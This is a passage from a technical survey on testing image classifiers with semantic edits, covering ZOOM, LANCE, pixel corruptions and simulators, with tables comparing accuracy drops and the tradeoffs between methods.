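Text-based methods begin with the name of the change. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, turn words into StyleGAN directions with a method called ZOOM. The user types an attribute such as "eyeglasses", and ZOOM computes its text difference Δt with CLIP, as UMO does for its candidate attributes. It converts this into a change in style values, Δs = MΔt. To build the matrix M, ZOOM changes each style channel and records how CLIP's vector for the picture moves. It then drops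 the channels where Δs is small. (As printed, the filter also drops large negative changes, so a reimplementation should compare absolute values.)

ZOOM gives each direction an edit strength and uses gradients to find the strengths, within a fixed limit, that most change the tested model's output. Its loss is similar to UMO's and penalizes changes to the true class or the picture's overall structure. When ZOOM varies one attribute at a time, the average change in the model's probability is that attribute's sensitivity score.

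Luo and colleagues identified bushy eyebrows as a notable influence on a ResNet-50 eyeglasses classifier. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues later found that eyebrow height strongly affected another ResNet-50 trained for the same task. In a study with 34 participants, people judged that the face edits had left the correct label unchanged in 91% to 94% of their answers.

ZOOM's results depend heavily on which attributes the user lists. With five attributes, the search changed an age classifier's answer on 62% of pictures. Adding "beard" raised this to 72%, "smiling" to 87% and "lipstick" to 91%. A tester who hadn't thought of smiling would have missed many of these failures without any sign that they existed.

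Naming an attribute in text doesn't guarantee that the edit changes only that attribute either. Luo and colleagues used CLIP to check that each edit mainly changed the intended attribute, but they had also used CLIP to find the directions, so the same error could affect both. They also used a generator trained on labeled attributes to test an age classifier with a planted bias. With this generator, they measured less sensitivity to attributes outside the planted bias, which they explain by the generator's cleaner separation of attributes. Some of the sensitivity measured with ZOOM may therefore come from entanglement between attributes.

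Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, let a language model suggest the changes and start from real photographs:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph.
2. A language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, an object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (for example, from a photo to a painting).
3. A filter rejects captions that change the correct class.
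4. Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match the new caption, reusing attention maps from the original to preserve the rest of the picture.
5. The tester compares the classifier's answers before and after the edit.

They applied this to 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers often rely on context. The table gives each model's accuracy:

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
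| Original | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Reconstructed without an edit | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Edited after a random word change | 78.8% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 50.1% |
| Edited by LANCE | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

The reconstructions had almost no effect, so inversion didn't cause the drop. Edits that changed the correct label could explain part of it. Fifteen people looked at 50 of the edited pictures and found the original label plausible in 95% of judgments. If the ResNet-50 was marked wrong on all of the other 5%, its accuracy on the valid pictures would be 74.0/0.95, or 77.9%, and the fall would be 2 points instead of 5.9.

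LANCE also found that how well the ResNet-50 recognized dog sleds depended on the breed of the dogs. No user had listed dog breed, so language-based methods can reveal attributes that the tester didn't suspect. But they can do this only if the caption mentions the relevant part of the picture and the language model changes that part of the caption. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are hard to put into words.

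Captions also give less control over the size of a change. A tester can ask for "dim light" and "very dim light", but the steps may not be equal, and "dim" may not mean the same in two photographs. ZOOM keeps a numerical edit strength because it turns the words into a direction. LANCE's main advantage over ZOOM is its range of subjects, since it doesn't need a StyleGAN for each kind of picture.

Later tools, including DILLEMA in 2025 and SeFaR in 2026, still test models on diffusion-edited images. LANCE used a captioner, a language model and an image generator from 2023 or earlier, so its error rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

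### Corruptions and simulators

Fixed corruptions and simulators can vary only the attributes someone has programmed, but their parameters are known exactly. A tester can raise every pixel's brightness by 20%, or place a simulated lamp 30 degrees to the left of a face. Corruptions take almost no compute and usually preserve the label, but brightening a photograph doesn't move its shadows, and Weißl and colleagues note that some pixel-based methods produce unnatural lighting. A simulator can cast the shadows correctly, but someone has to build the scenes, and the results may not carry over to real photographs.

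### Which method suits which test?

| Method | Can the tester name the change? | Can they set its size? | Can it reveal an unlisted attribute? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace and SeFa | Yes, after inspection | Yes, in latent units | Yes | Inspecting directions |
| Mimicry | Only as "more like that class" | Partly, through the mixing weights | Yes, but unnamed | A search for each test |
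| Latent Anchor | Only as "more like that class" | Yes, as a share of the way to the anchor | Yes, but unnamed | Checking labels |
| CIT4DNN | Only after inspection | Yes, as latent ranges | Yes, but unnamed | Running two models and inspecting disagreements |
| ZOOM | Yes, in advance | Yes, in latent units | No | A gradient search for each picture |
| LANCE | Yes, from the caption | Only roughly | Yes, if a caption can describe it | Inverting and editing each photograph |
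| HyNeA | Only after inspection | No | Yes, but unnamed | One to four minutes per test |
| Corruptions | Yes | Exactly | No | Very little |
| Simulators | Yes | Exactly | No | Building scenes |

If the tester already suspects that lighting is the problem, a brightness corruption is the easiest first check. A simulator is better when the angle of the light matters and suitable scenes already exist. ZOOM is a reasonable choice for attributes such as beards, which have no simple pixel formula, if a good StyleGAN exists for the subject. For varied photographs that no StyleGAN covers, caption editing is more practical if the tester can accept coarse steps.

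Latent Anchor and Mimicry suit a tester who wants many pictures near a class boundary and doesn't need to know which attribute moved them there. Latent Anchor is faster, but people still have to check the labels. CIT4DNN is a better choice when the tester wants to cover unusual combinations and has a second model available. HyNeA is worth the resources it takes when the tester needs realistic failures from a diffusion model and has access to the tested model's gradients.

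Unsupervised directions are the better choice when a good GAN exists, nobody knows which attribute might cause failures, and the tester wants to apply the same change to many images. They also combine well with methods that have exact parameters. For example, a tester could use SeFa to discover that side lighting affects the eyeglasses classifier, then use a simulator to measure the angle at which the classifier starts to fail.
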